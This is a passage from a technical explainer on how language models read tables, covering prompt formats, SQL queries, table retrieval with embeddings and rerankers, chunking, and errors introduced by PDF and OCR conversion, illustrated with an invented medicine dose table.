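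Researchers could test this account by training copies of one model on the same tables and questions, one copy for each format and one on a mixture, and then testing every copy on every format. If the account is right, each single-format copy should do best on its own format, and the mixed copy should do nearly as well as the matching single-format copy on every format. They could then repeat the test with more training data to see whether the advantage of a matching format shrinks.

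Until someone does this, a developer who fine-tunes a model should use the same text format in training and in operation, or train on several if the incoming tables vary. Fine-tuning can also help small models a great deal. Kim and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters on 3,472 questions about tables written in LTEM, a format the models had never seen. Accuracy on new tables rose from 36% to 71% for Gemma-3-4B, from 49% to 76% for Qwen3-4B and from 54% to 74% for Phi-4-mini. Qwen3-4B's lookup accuracy rose from 82% to 98%. These gains reflect practice with both the format and the questions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two.

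### What matters more than the format

Builders should probably spend their effort on something other than table format. In the telecom test, the choice among HTML, JSON and Markdown changed any one model's score by at most 3.4 points, while the choice of model changed the score by 35. Accuracy also varied with question type and table size. Qwen3-32B answered 94.7% of direct lookups correctly but only 62.5% of questions that combined several conditions. It got every question right on small tables and 88% right on large ones.

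The software that first extracts tables from documents can also matter more than the format in which it writes them. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared three such programs with three models each, and average accuracy was 50.4%, 38.4% and 31.1%. (The best of the three is a product of Databricks, which also built the benchmark.)

Joining linked tables before giving them to the model also greatly improves accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave models either several linked tables about airline flights or one table that already combined them. With the combined table, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 48.4% to 54.5% for GPT-4o mini. If a system must use a brand name to look up an active ingredient and then use the ingredient to look up a dose, it would be sensible to join the two tables in code and give the model the result.

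Format is therefore secondary only if builders avoid the bad ones. JSON lowered the lookup scores of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in TQA-Bench by more than 20 points, and Qwen3-235B scored about 15 points lower with LaTeX than with LTEM. The order of the cells can matter even more, since column-major text helped small models with wide tables and hurt them with tall ones. Making sure that the chosen model can read the chosen format at all is much more useful to a builder than finding the best format to within a point.

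### Having the model write a query

A model doesn't have to read the table. If the table is in a database, the model can write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database returns the value:

```
SELECT single_dose_mg FROM doses WHERE weight_kg = 20;
```

The prompt needs to include only the names of the table and its columns. The database finds the row and column, so the model doesn't have to count entries, and the length of the table hardly matters.

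Qiu and colleagues compared reading with querying on 700 questions at each size of database. These are the percentages of correct answers for the smallest databases (about 5,400 tokens in Markdown) and the largest (about 41,700):

| Model | Reading, small | Query, small | Reading, large | Query, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.4 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.9 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
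| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 33.4 | 32.6 | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.6 | 22.9 | 35.9 | 18.6 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the strongest models do better when they read the tables directly. Reading was usually more accurate than querying, although accuracy fell less with queries as the databases grew.

However, the comparison favours reading, because a model that read the tables chose from four options, while a query had to produce the answer itself. Qiu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini without options on the 700 questions about the smallest databases. Its accuracy when reading fell from 60.9% to 33.7%, which was 22.7 points below the 56.4% its queries scored on the same questions. They did this check for only one model, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1's large lead for reading would remain without the options. The check is closer to practice than the main result, since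 most real uses don't come with four options.

Another option is to give the model a tool for writing and running code along with the table. This made little difference to GPT-5.1, whose accuracy rose from 87.3% to 87.5% on the smallest databases and from 74.4% to 77.5% on the largest. On lookups it scored about 94% to 95% with or without the tool. Using the tool was optional, so the result doesn't show what would happen if every lookup had to go through code.

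Queries can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues describe a specialised query-writing model that used counts to answer questions about differences between values and wrote incomplete formulas for correlations, and the database still ran the queries. A dose lookup can fail in the same way, because a query for `daily_max_mg` at 20 kg is valid SQL and returns 1,200 even if the user needed a different value.

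A wrong query is easier to catch than a misread cell. The query includes the column name, so a program can check that a question about a single dose led to `single_dose_mg`. If a parent asks about a child who weighs 22 kg and the table has no row for that weight, a query for exactly 22 kg returns nothing, whereas a model reading the text may use the nearest row without warning. Querying requires a table that is already clean, with one heading per column and numbers stored as numbers.

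### A procedure for the dose table

For a lookup in the dose table, the evidence supports roughly this order of decisions:

1. **Use a query if the table is available as structured data.** The program should check that the query names the expected column and returns exactly one row, and it should pass on the unit with the value. The model then only has to turn the question into a weight and a column name.

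2. **If the model has to read the table, give every column one complete name.** If "Dose" stands above two columns, the names should become "Dose > Single (mg)" and "Dose > Daily maximum (mg)". HTML is worth its extra length mainly when merged cells carry meaning that such names can't express.

3. **Start with Markdown for a table of this size.** It did well with small and large models alike, and its bars keep the 1,200 in one cell even if the printed comma survives, unlike unquoted CSV. With only 16 numbers, the difference in token cost is negligible. For thousands of long tables, carefully quoted CSV is a reasonable way to save about 30%.

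4. **Cut a wide table down before changing its format.** If the guide had 40 columns, ordinary code could keep the weight and the few columns that concern doses. Where that isn't possible, a layout that puts each column name next to its values deserves a test, especially with a small model.

5. **Test the actual model on tables like this one.** The dose table has 12 values to look up besides the weights. Twelve right answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 22%, so the test needs many similar tables. About 300 lookups without an error would bring that limit down to 1%. The numbers should differ from those in any published guide so that the model can't answer from memory, and the questions should not offer options.

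6. **Compare two or three formats on the same questions and look at the errors.** A difference of a few answers is no reason to switch, and the shorter format can then win. If one format produces values from the wrong column and another doesn't, that is a better reason to choose than a small lead in average accuracy. The test has to be run again whenever the model changes, since the next version may read the same text differently.

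## Finding the right table by search

A good prompt format helps only if the prompt includes the right table. A dosing guide may contain hundreds of tables, so a retrieval system usually picks a few for the model to read. It chooses them using its own text version of each table.

### How search matches a question to a table

The usual method has four steps:

1. Software serialises every table, ideally together with its title.
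2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each text, often about a thousand numbers long, and the system stores it in an index.
3. When someone asks a question, the same model computes an embedding of the question.
4. The system scores every table against the question and puts the best one, or the best few, into the prompt.

A common score is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, z) = \frac{q \cdot z}{\|q\|\,\|z\|}$$

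Here q is the embedding of the question and z is the embedding of a table. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

HTML tags, JSON braces and repeated column names change a table's embedding without changing the table's content. Two text forms of the dose table get different embeddings, and one may be closer than the other to the embedding of a parent's question. Length can also matter, because many embedding models cut off input after a fixed number of tokens, and a wordy format reaches that limit after fewer rows.

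Recall@1 is the share of questions for which the search ranks the right table first. Recall@5 is the share for which the right table is among the first five.

### How much the text format changes the ranking

In *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability*, Bhandari, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same tables in 17 text forms and searched them with four models. MPNet, BGE-M3 and ReasonIR produce ordinary embeddings. SPLADE gives each text a weight for every word in a large vocabulary, most of them zero, so its matching depends more directly on individual words.

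The 17 forms included common file formats, plain strings, tables with shuffled rows or columns, and versions with added definitions of the column types. The table shows Recall@1 for two of the three test collections, WikiTableQuestions (2,044 tables) and NQ-Tables (169,898 tables, with questions from real users).

| Collection and model | Lowest of 17 | Highest of 17 | CSV | Markdown | HTML | JSON |
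|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions, MPNet | 0.087 | 0.247 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| WikiTableQuestions, ReasonIR | 0.224 | 0.370 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| WikiTableQuestions, BGE-M3 | 0.220 | 0.315 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| WikiTableQuestions, SPLADE | 0.288 | 0.444 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| NQ-Tables, MPNet | 0.013 | 0.275 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| NQ-Tables, ReasonIR | 0.083 | 0.342 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
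| NQ-Tables, BGE-M3 | 0.071 | 0.335 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| NQ-Tables, SPLADE | 0.087 | 0.331 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The tests used 4,200 questions for WikiTableQuestions and 966 for NQ-Tables, too many for chance to explain the larger gaps. But the full ranges overstate how much the format matters for most developers, because the lowest scores often come from unusual forms, such as the one with added column definitions that gave MPNet its 0.013. Among the four common formats, BGE-M3 hardly varies on WikiTableQuestions, while MPNet finds the right table more than twice as often with CSV as with HTML.

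No format is best for every model. HTML is the worst of the four for MPNet on both collections, but the best for ReasonIR on WikiTableQuestions. Input length limits may explain part of this. MPNet and SPLADE normally accept at most about 512 tokens, compared with about 8,000 for BGE-M3, so HTML tags may have pushed many rows out of MPNet's input.

### Averaging the embeddings of several formats

Bhandari and colleagues' remedy is to embed each table in several formats and store the average, called the centroid:

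$$c(T) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} z_s(T), \qquad z_s(T) = \mu(T) + \delta_s(T)$$

T is the table, S is the set of formats, and z_s(T) is the embedding of the table in format s. The method models this embedding as the sum of a part that reflects the content, μ(T), and a shift caused by the format, δ_s(T). The centroid equals μ(T) plus the average shift, so it recovers the content only if the shifts roughly cancel.

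The shifts caused by different formats may not cancel out if several formats move every table in a similar direction. For MPNet, formats with column definitions had a constant shift about 1.5 times as large as the shift that varied by table. For SPLADE, the constant shift was larger in every format.

A constant shift does less harm when the whole index uses one format than when it mixes formats. Adding the same vector to every table's embedding changes each table's dot product with the question by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Cosine similarity also divides by vector length, so the ranking can still change if that measure is used. In a mixed index, the shift raises some tables' scores relative to others for reasons unrelated to their content.

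On WikiTableQuestions, the average did about as well as the best single format for three of the models and better for BGE-M3 (0.35 against 0.315). On NQ-Tables, it did worse than the best format for all four models (0.20 against 0.275 for MPNet). Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who can't test formats, but it requires running the embedding model once for each format.

To avoid that overhead, Bhandari and colleagues trained an adapter, a small network that adds a correction to the embedding of a single format. Training moved the embeddings of each table's versions closer together but kept them near their original positions, because the unmodified model still embeds the questions.

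The adapter mainly helped weak formats. It raised MPNet's Recall@1 with HTML on WikiTableQuestions from 0.09 to 0.18, but CSV without an adapter already scored 0.24, so changing the format would have been simpler and better. On NQ-Tables, the adapter lowered MPNet's score with CSV from 0.28 to 0.22. It lowered SPLADE's CSV score more, from 0.33 to 0.16, probably because the correction put small values where SPLADE's vectors should have zeros.

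### A correct reading of the wrong table

Suppose the invented medicine is a liquid sold in two strengths. The dose table, which gives 300 mg as 10 ml, belongs to the 30 mg/ml bottle. The table for the 60 mg/ml bottle differs only in its last column:

| Body weight (kg) | Single dose (mg) | Daily maximum (mg) | Volume per dose (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 600 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 300 | 1,200 | 5 |
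| 30 | 450 | 1,800 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 600 | 2,400 | 10 |

A parent with the stronger bottle asks how many millilitres to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The right answer is 5 ml, but if the search returns the table for the weaker bottle, the model can read the 20 kg row correctly and still answer 10 ml. From the stronger bottle, that is 600 mg, twice the correct dose. Checking the answer against the retrieved table would not catch the mistake, because 10 ml is in the right row and column. Comparing answers across prompt formats would not catch it either, because the model would probably give 10 ml in all of them.

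Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, measured how often search confuses such sibling tables. They made near copies of tables from public databases, removing a necessary column or deleting or replacing rows so that the question could not be answered from the copy. The test has 209 questions and 637 tables, and each question can be answered from only one table.

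The largest embedding model tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, ranked a table from the right group of siblings first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the right table first for only 18.2%. When its top-ranked table came from the right group, it was therefore the right table about 27% of the time. This is close to what random choice within the group would give (22%, or 30% if siblings that lack a column are excluded).

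These errors carried over to the answers. A language model reached an F1 of 0.755 when it received the right table and 0.330 when it received the five best search results. The right table was among those five for 66.5% of the questions, so one would expect an F1 of roughly 0.50 if the other four did no harm. The sibling tables seem to have misled the model even when the right table was in the prompt.

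Tian and colleagues built this test to be hard, but a smaller test with a company's real tables, split by period or department, gave a similar result. Across its 77 questions, the embedding model Jina ranked a table from the right group first 94.8% of the time, but it ranked the right table first 14.3% of the time.

Poor retrieval also lowers accuracy on financial reports. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025), in *T²-RAGBench*, asked 23,088 questions with numerical answers about 7,318 documents containing text and tables. Llama 3.3 70B answered 72.7% correctly when it received the right document and 35.8% when a basic embedding search chose three documents for it. Both figures may overstate accuracy for a use like dosing, because the scoring accepts answers that are off by a factor of ten, such as 3,000 instead of 300.

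### Why embeddings confuse sibling tables

An embedding summarises a whole table before anyone asks a question. The tables for two strengths of one medicine share nearly all their words and numbers, so their embeddings are almost the same. If the strength appears only in a title that the software left out, the tables differ only in their volumes.

Embeddings are also poor at representing which values belong together. *TEmBed-T* (Poostforoushan, Vogel and Binnig, 2026) made two altered copies of each test table. One reordered the rows and columns but kept each row's values together, so the facts stayed the same. The other swapped values within columns, so that the 20 kg row might show the dose for 40 kg. An embedding passed if it placed the reordered copy closer to the original than the swapped one.

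Three text embedding models passed only 13% to 20% of the time on average, and never on a collection of mostly numerical tables, partly because reordering a table changes its embedding a lot. When the reordering was slight, the models passed 57% to 84% of the time. HyTrel, a model designed for tables, passed 87% of the main test but was the worst of the five methods at finding tables for questions, so it isn't a ready replacement.

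A reranker helps more. This model reads the question together with each of the best candidates and then reorders them, so it can check whether a table contains the strength the question asks about. In Tian and colleagues' test, a reranker of the same size as the embedding model raised Recall@1 from 18.2% to 57.4%. Training a smaller embedding model on sibling tables raised its Recall@1 on that test to 49.3%, but the trained model found the right table for only 6.5% of the questions about the company's tables.

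Even with the reranker, the wrong table ranked first for more than four in ten questions. For medicines, it would be safer to store each table's name, strength and edition as separate fields and use ordinary code to exclude tables that don't match. If the parent hasn't given the strength, the system should ask for it.

### Why two studies disagree about format

Tian and colleagues conclude that text format is not the main cause of sibling errors. Across six formats, Recall@1 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranged from 0.186 to 0.257. This narrow range seems to conflict with the large differences Bhandari and colleagues found.

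The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the six-format comparison used a subset of the questions. Its scores are consistent with a total of 70 questions, so the range would be from 13 to 18 correct tables. A second model, Stella, scored from 0.086 with HTML to 0.314 with each row written as a sentence. This spread is wider than that of any model Bhandari and colleagues tested on WikiTableQuestions, and HTML was again a poor choice for a model sensitive to format.

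The competing tables differ too. In Bhandari and colleagues' collections, most come from other Wikipedia pages, and a change of format can bring a table on another subject to the top. In the sibling test, they are near copies of the right table. A search model that picks almost at random among these near copies will find the right one about equally often in any format, so the average stays stable even if individual results change. Individual results did change when Tian and colleagues switched Qwen3-Embedding-4B from a mixture of formats to a single one. The same table stayed in first place for only 39% to 59% of the questions.

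Which formats are compared also matters. Poostforoushan and colleagues compared only CSV and Markdown, on five collections. They used mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right table comes first, half a point if it comes second, a third of a point if it comes third, and so on. For each of three models, the average scores with the two formats differed by at most 0.014. The choice between them may therefore make little difference, but SPLADE did much better with CSV, so a short test is worthwhile.

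### Splitting a long table into chunks

Search systems usually cut long documents into pieces, called chunks, and embed each piece separately. If a cut falls after the 20 kg row of the dose table, the next chunk begins like this:

```
30,450,1800,15
40,600,2400,20
```

The medicine's name and strength, the column names and the units are all in another chunk, so a question about the single dose at 30 kg shares almost no words with this chunk. If the search still finds it, the model has to guess which number is the dose.

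Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured this loss in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Some of its tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million), so a missing unit can cause a hundredfold error. The unit is typically 13 lines above the number. They compared ordinary chunks with chunks to which a program had added the nearest unit and year headings, and counted how many chunks containing numbers lacked a unit or year heading.

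| Chunk size (characters) | Ordinary: no unit | Ordinary: no year | Headings added: no unit | Headings added: no year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 73.8% | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 45.9% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 40.5% | 0.4% | 27.2% |

Adding the headings almost eliminates missing units at 2,000 characters. Tamang and colleagues regard the remaining 28% or so without a year as a limit of splitting a document in advance. But their program searched back only 200 lines, so one that stored the year from the start of each table might do better.

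They did not measure how many wrong answers the missing headings caused, because every method that searched chunks in their main test used the improved chunks. Even with those chunks, embedding search led to a correct answer for only 3 of 24 lookups. BM25, a much older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, led to correct answers for 15. Embeddings may not separate similar-looking numbers well, while BM25 easily matches an exact row label. The test covered only one document and a small set of questions, and BM25 isn't always the better choice. In Tian and colleagues' test, which deliberately reworded questions and column names, BM25 ranked the right table first for only 1 of 209 questions.

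Retrieval also depends on where a table is cut into chunks. In *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Guttal, Magotra and colleagues (2026) wrote each row of a table of legal clauses as key-value text and cut inside a row only when it was too long for one chunk. Compared with the original method, this raised Recall@1 from 0.366 to 0.754 with BM25, and from 0.347 to 0.539 with a combination of BM25 and embeddings. Key-value text with ordinary cuts scored slightly below the original method in both cases, so repeating the column names did not help when the cuts separated them from the rest of the row.

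The size of these gains may not carry over to dose tables. Each query consisted of a contract's name and a legal question, and a chunk counted as correct if it contained both. The test therefore rewarded keeping those two fields together and did not check numerical answers.

Smaller pieces can work well if each one is complete. When Tian and colleagues searched within the right table, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the right row first 87.1% of the time if every row had its own embedding, but ranked the right chunk first only 38.7% of the time with chunks of ten rows. Scoring each table by its best-matching row also raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's Recall@1 for whole tables from 0.182 to 0.282. For the dose table, a complete row would look like this:

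```
medicine: X; strength: 30 mg/ml; weight_kg: 30; single_dose_mg: 450; daily_max_mg: 1800; volume_ml: 15
```

The row keeps its meaning wherever the document is split, and both the search and the model can use the strength it contains. The index can also link each row to the full table, so that the prompt includes any footnotes that change the dose.

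## Checking for tables damaged in document conversion

A complete, well-indexed row still gives the wrong dose if a number changed before the row was indexed. Web extractors start from HTML, which marks every cell. But many dosing guides and company reports are PDFs or scans, so a converter has to work out the rows and columns from how the page looks.

### How a page becomes a table

A PDF made on a computer usually stores its characters as text, each with a position on the page, but often has no record of which characters form a cell. A converter can copy every character correctly and still group them wrongly. In the financial report that Tamang and colleagues searched, one statement lists interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent. The converter put the digits in one cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so 11.00 became 1100.

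Conversion damaged 3.0% of the rows with numbers in that report, and 0.09% contained a number with the wrong magnitude. The damaged rows were clustered, so the risk was much higher for some questions than these averages suggest. Tamang and colleagues had chosen this converter over three others. One of those put thirty table rows into a single cell, and another separated the row labels from their numbers.

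A scan is only an image, so the converter also has to recognise the characters (optical character recognition, or OCR). *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces the PureDocBench test, sorts converters into three groups. Multi-stage systems find the regions of a page, such as paragraphs and tables, and then read each one. End-to-end systems turn the page image into marked-up text in one step. The third group is general models that accept images, such as Claude and Gemini. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DOCR-Inspector*, note that mistakes build up from step to step in multi-stage systems, while models that read the image directly sometimes add content that isn't on the page, especially when the scan is poor.

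Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, list 57 types of table error and give most of them a severity level. A critical error can mislead a reader, a major error leaves a visible gap, and a minor error preserves the meaning. Here are eight of the types, with invented examples from the dose table:

| Error | Possible effect on the dose table | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Row missing | The 20 kg row disappears | critical |
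| Empty cell skipped | The rest of the row moves left, and a daily maximum lands under "Single dose" | critical |
| Headers shifted one column | "Single dose" stands above the daily maximums | critical |
| Values shifted one row | The 20 kg row shows 450, the dose for 30 kg | critical |
| Footnote mark read as a digit | 300 with footnote 1 becomes 3001 | critical |
| Merged heading loses its width | "Dose" covers one column instead of two, and "Volume" moves above the daily maximums | major |
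| Unit dropped | "Single dose (mg)" becomes "Single dose" | major |
| Thousands separator removed | 1,200 becomes 1200 | minor |

The levels are the researchers' judgments, and users can change them. Someone extracting doses might well call a dropped unit critical, because milligrams and micrograms differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Why a high score can hide a wrong dose

Many conversion scores average the similarity between the converted table and a correct one. If one cell out of n is wrong, an average over cells falls by at most 1/n, however serious the error is. Doulcet and colleagues show this with the table score from the first version of ParseBench. It gave 98.7 out of 100 to a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers, but only 13.2 to a table whose rows and columns were swapped, although every value kept both of its labels.

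Their new score compares each value together with its labels, for example 300 with "20 kg" and "Single dose (mg)". The final score is the lower of two numbers:

$$S = \min(m, c)$$

Here m measures how much of the content the converter recovered, and c is a cap that falls with each error according to its severity. A critical error should lower c by at least 10 points and a major one by at least 5. A minor error should lower it by between 1 and 25 points, and a harmless change of notation should not lower it at all.

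The dose table has 12 values besides the weights. If 300 becomes 350, 11 of the 12 still match and m is 91.7, but the cap lowers the score to 90. In a table with 459 values, one such error would leave m at 99.8, and the cap would still limit the score to 90 or less.

Doulcet and colleagues also measured how closely different metrics for scoring tables matched their severity levels, with 100 as full agreement. Their own metric scored 87.8, and the next best scored 58.2. They had tuned theirs on the same kind of test cases, so part of its lead comes from that tuning. The best table results on their benchmark were 94.6 for LlamaParse, 94.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 92.8 for a version of Gemini 4. LlamaParse is a product of LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark.

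Even a severity-aware score doesn't show a parent whether the one wrong number in a table is the dose for a 20 kg child. The list of detected errors that comes with each score is more useful for this, but producing it requires a correct version of the table, which nobody has for a newly converted document.

### Scores on clean and degraded pages

PureDocBench shows how much the condition of the page matters. It contains 1,475 generated pages, each in three versions. The first is a clean image, and the second has simulated damage, such as faded ink, photocopying or heavy compression. The third is a recaptured image, such as a photo of a printout or a screen. The researchers tested 58 models released up to September 2026.

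The table scores below are TEDS scores, which compare tables as trees of cells. Ma, Qiu and colleagues used the same measure for web extractors, but the scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.2 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| TeleOCR | 91.1 | 82.9 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.8 | 88.8 | 82.5 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | 89.2 | 86.7 | 77.9 |
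| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 86.8 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9 | 80.3 | 69.8 |

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of all 58 models on tables in both clean and recaptured pages, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored well above it on pages with simulated damage. TeleOCR, a specialised multi-stage system, lost almost 15 points between clean and recaptured pages, while Gemini 3.6 Flash lost fewer than 5. A builder whose users will photograph leaflets should therefore choose a converter by its results on photographs.

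The scores on the recaptured images are slightly too low, because human reviewers could not reliably read 83 of the images, mostly of long pages. Leaving those out raised overall scores by 2.3 points on average. But language models generated the pages and a browser rendered them, so the test has little in common with an old printed guide full of handwritten corrections.

TEDS is an average too, so a score of 92 doesn't show how many of the converted tables have no wrong numbers. The individual errors are more informative. On a clean page, the converter GLM-OCR changed a total from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00, although it copied the same amount correctly in words. Another converter, HunyuanOCR, left $3,845.00 out of the total row of a medical bill and widened the label next to it to fill the space.

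### What conversion errors do to answers

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, measured how document conversion affects the answers of a complete retrieval system. They collected 570 difficult documents from industry, including very wide pages, watermarked pages and tables that continue across pages. GPT-5 answered 89.8% of the questions correctly when it received passages from a correct transcription, and 73.5% when the passages came from converted text.

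Tables split across pages did worse than that average. With the PaddleOCR-VL converter, the search found 11.1 points less of the needed evidence, and answer accuracy fell by 22.0 points. The larger fall in accuracy suggests that the model often received the relevant passage but could not use it. A page break can separate rows from their column names, just as a cut between chunks can.

High table scores on OmniDocBench, a widely used benchmark, were a poor guide to performance on these documents. Hunyuan-OCR's table score fell from 91.8 on OmniDocBench to 52.5 on these documents, and PaddleOCR-VL's fell from 90.9 to 72.0.

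Some documents had the opposite problem, with good conversion scores but bad answers. Where colour, underlining or crossing-out carried meaning, the average conversion score was 82.9%, but answer accuracy was only 52.8%. Sun and colleagues give the example of a contract that crosses out "ninety (90)" days and replaces it with "sixty (60)". The converter kept all the words but lost the strikethrough. In a dosing guide, a crossed-out 250 next to its replacement, 300, would come out as `250 300`, with nothing to show which dose is current.

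With the same search results, GPT-5 was about 20 points less accurate when given page images instead of the converted text, scoring 52.9%. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current ones may do better.

### Whether the model notices the damage

A model could in principle check a conversion by comparing the text with the page. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 242 tables, asking each model to identify the types of error in the converted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 32.9 out of 100, and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task reached 62.1. Gemini scored 82.0 at judging whether a table contained any error, but 196 of the 242 tables did, so a checker that called every table faulty would also have scored well.

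In many systems, the model that answers the question receives only the converted text, so it has to detect any damage without the original page. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* tested this with three models and a set of questions called RADAR-T. Each faulty table in the set contains one of five kinds of error: missing values, bad values, outliers, formatting errors or logical inconsistencies. These errors were introduced deliberately, so they resemble conversion damage but don't come from actual conversions.

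Human reviewers checked 154 of the tables and marked the cells that matter for each question:

$$C = E \cap D(Q)$$

E is the set of cells with errors, and D(Q) is the set of cells that can affect the answer to question Q. C is the set of cells in both. A wrong volume in the 40 kg row is in E, but it can't affect the answer to a question about the single dose at 20 kg, so it is not in C.

In 60 of the tables, 12 with each kind of error, the researchers moved the rows containing these cells as a block from the front to the back. The values, question and correct answer stayed the same. A model succeeded only if it named all of these rows.

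| Model | Faulty rows at the front | Faulty rows at the back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Even with the faulty rows in the better position, the models missed at least one in 27% to 41% of cases. The measure is also generous, because it ignores false alarms, and a model that named every row in the table would score 100%. Allowing the models to inspect the table with code made the effect of position smaller but did not remove it. (In the "wide" layouts mentioned earlier, the faulty rows were spread apart.)

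### Finding an error and knowing what to do about it

The second experiment did not require the models to find the errors. They answered questions about three versions of all 154 tables. One was the original. In another, a marker surrounded each faulty value that mattered, and the prompt explained that these values were wrong. In the third, the reviewers had repaired the table.

Marking the errors in the original tables changed accuracy only slightly, and the changes could be due to chance. Repairing the errors had a large effect. When the models could run code, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 points higher with repaired tables than with marked ones. The models' main difficulty was therefore choosing what to do about an error, even when its exact location was marked.

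The reviewers edited a value if the rest of the table supported a correction, and otherwise removed the row from the calculation. If the single dose at 20 kg read 3,000, the other rows would support an edit, because each gives 15 mg per kilogram. Removing a row can make sense when the question asks for an average over a long table, but it doesn't help a parent who needs the dose at 20 kg, because that row contains the answer.

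Some of the gap may arise simply because code needs a column of numbers, and a marker around a value turns it into text that the model first has to clean up. The repaired tables also relied on careful human work, so an automatic method would probably gain less.

The researchers built such a method, which shows a model several copies of the table with the rows in different random orders and combines the errors the model reports. The model then checks each reported error, makes the edits or removals it can justify, and answers the question. Across all 313 RADAR-T questions and five models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 18.5 points over a model that simply used code, although the gain for one of the five could be due to chance. The extra model calls add cost to every question. A dosing guide rarely changes, so checking its tables once, when they are converted, is cheaper.

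### Checks that ordinary code can run

Ordinary code can check a converted table before any model reads it. The correct dose table has four rows of data and four columns, and the values in every column rise with weight. The single dose is 15 mg per kilogram, the daily maximum is four times the single dose, and each millilitre contains 30 mg. The code can test whether the converted table fits each of these facts, and can compare it with a second conversion of the same page.

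| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows and columns | The 30 kg row is missing | The single dose at 20 kg changes from 300 to 350 |
| Units | "Single dose (mg)" becomes "Single dose (g)" | "Single dose (mg)" and "Daily maximum (mg)" change places |
| Values rise with weight | 300 becomes 800, which is more than the 450 in the next row | 300 becomes 350 |
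| Ratios between columns | 300 becomes 350, and the daily maximum is no longer four times the single dose | The 30 kg row is missing |
| Two converters | One reads 350 and the other 300 | Both read 350 because of the same smudge |

**Row and column counts** need an expected number from outside the converted text, such as a person's count of the rows on the page. Without that number, a table that has lost one of its four rows can look complete. A converter can also drop a value and widen another cell to fill the gap, as HunyuanOCR did with the label in the medical bill. That row kept its full width, so a column count would not have caught the error.

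**Checking that values rise** is easy but misses many errors. Changing one digit of a dose of 300 can produce 27 other numbers, including 000. Twenty of them lie between the neighbouring doses of 150 and 450, so this check catches only seven.

**Ratios** catch all 27 and can show which number is wrong. If the single dose at 20 kg is given as 350, it is inconsistent with the weight, the daily maximum and the volume. Those three are still consistent with one another, which suggests that the single dose is wrong.

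Dosing guides often round doses or stop increasing them above a certain weight, so a check for exact ratios would raise false alarms. Allowing a difference of 5% would avoid some of these, but the check would then miss a 300 that had become 310. The expected ratios should come from someone who knows the medicine, because code that infers them from a damaged table may build the table's errors into the ratios.

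**Comparing two converters** works best if they tend to fail in different ways. For a PDF that contains text, one converter could copy the stored characters, which is likely to get the digits right but may put them in the wrong cell. The other could read the page as an image, which lets it use the visible layout, though it may misread a digit.

If each converter misread 1% of cells and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same cell once in 10,000 cells. The real rate will be higher because a smudge or a confusing layout can cause errors in both. A second image of the same page may also help. In PureDocBench, Gemini-3.1-Pro misread a growth figure of +11% as 112% on the page with simulated damage but read it correctly on the other two versions. A second image doesn't always help, since GLM-OCR left out the same number on both the clean and the recaptured version of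 another page.

Before comparing two outputs, the code should remove differences that don't matter, such as empty columns or the comma in 1,200. Tamang and colleagues' converter added an empty first column to 4,685 rows, and a simple cell-by-cell comparison would have reported an error in every one.

When a check fails, the system should withhold the table until someone has compared it with the original page. The ratios may suggest that 350 should be 300, but code should not make that change automatically. The guide might contain an exception to the pattern, in which case the change would replace a correct dose with a wrong one.

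## Measuring whether confidence falls when a table is misread

A model can take the wrong cell from a table even when the table's conversion passes every check. If the model's confidence fell whenever that happened, people could check the doubtful answers by hand and accept the rest. But for most models tested on tables, stated confidence hardly falls. Comparing several answers to the same question is a better way to detect misreadings, though it misses some of the most dangerous errors.

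### Five ways to get a confidence figure

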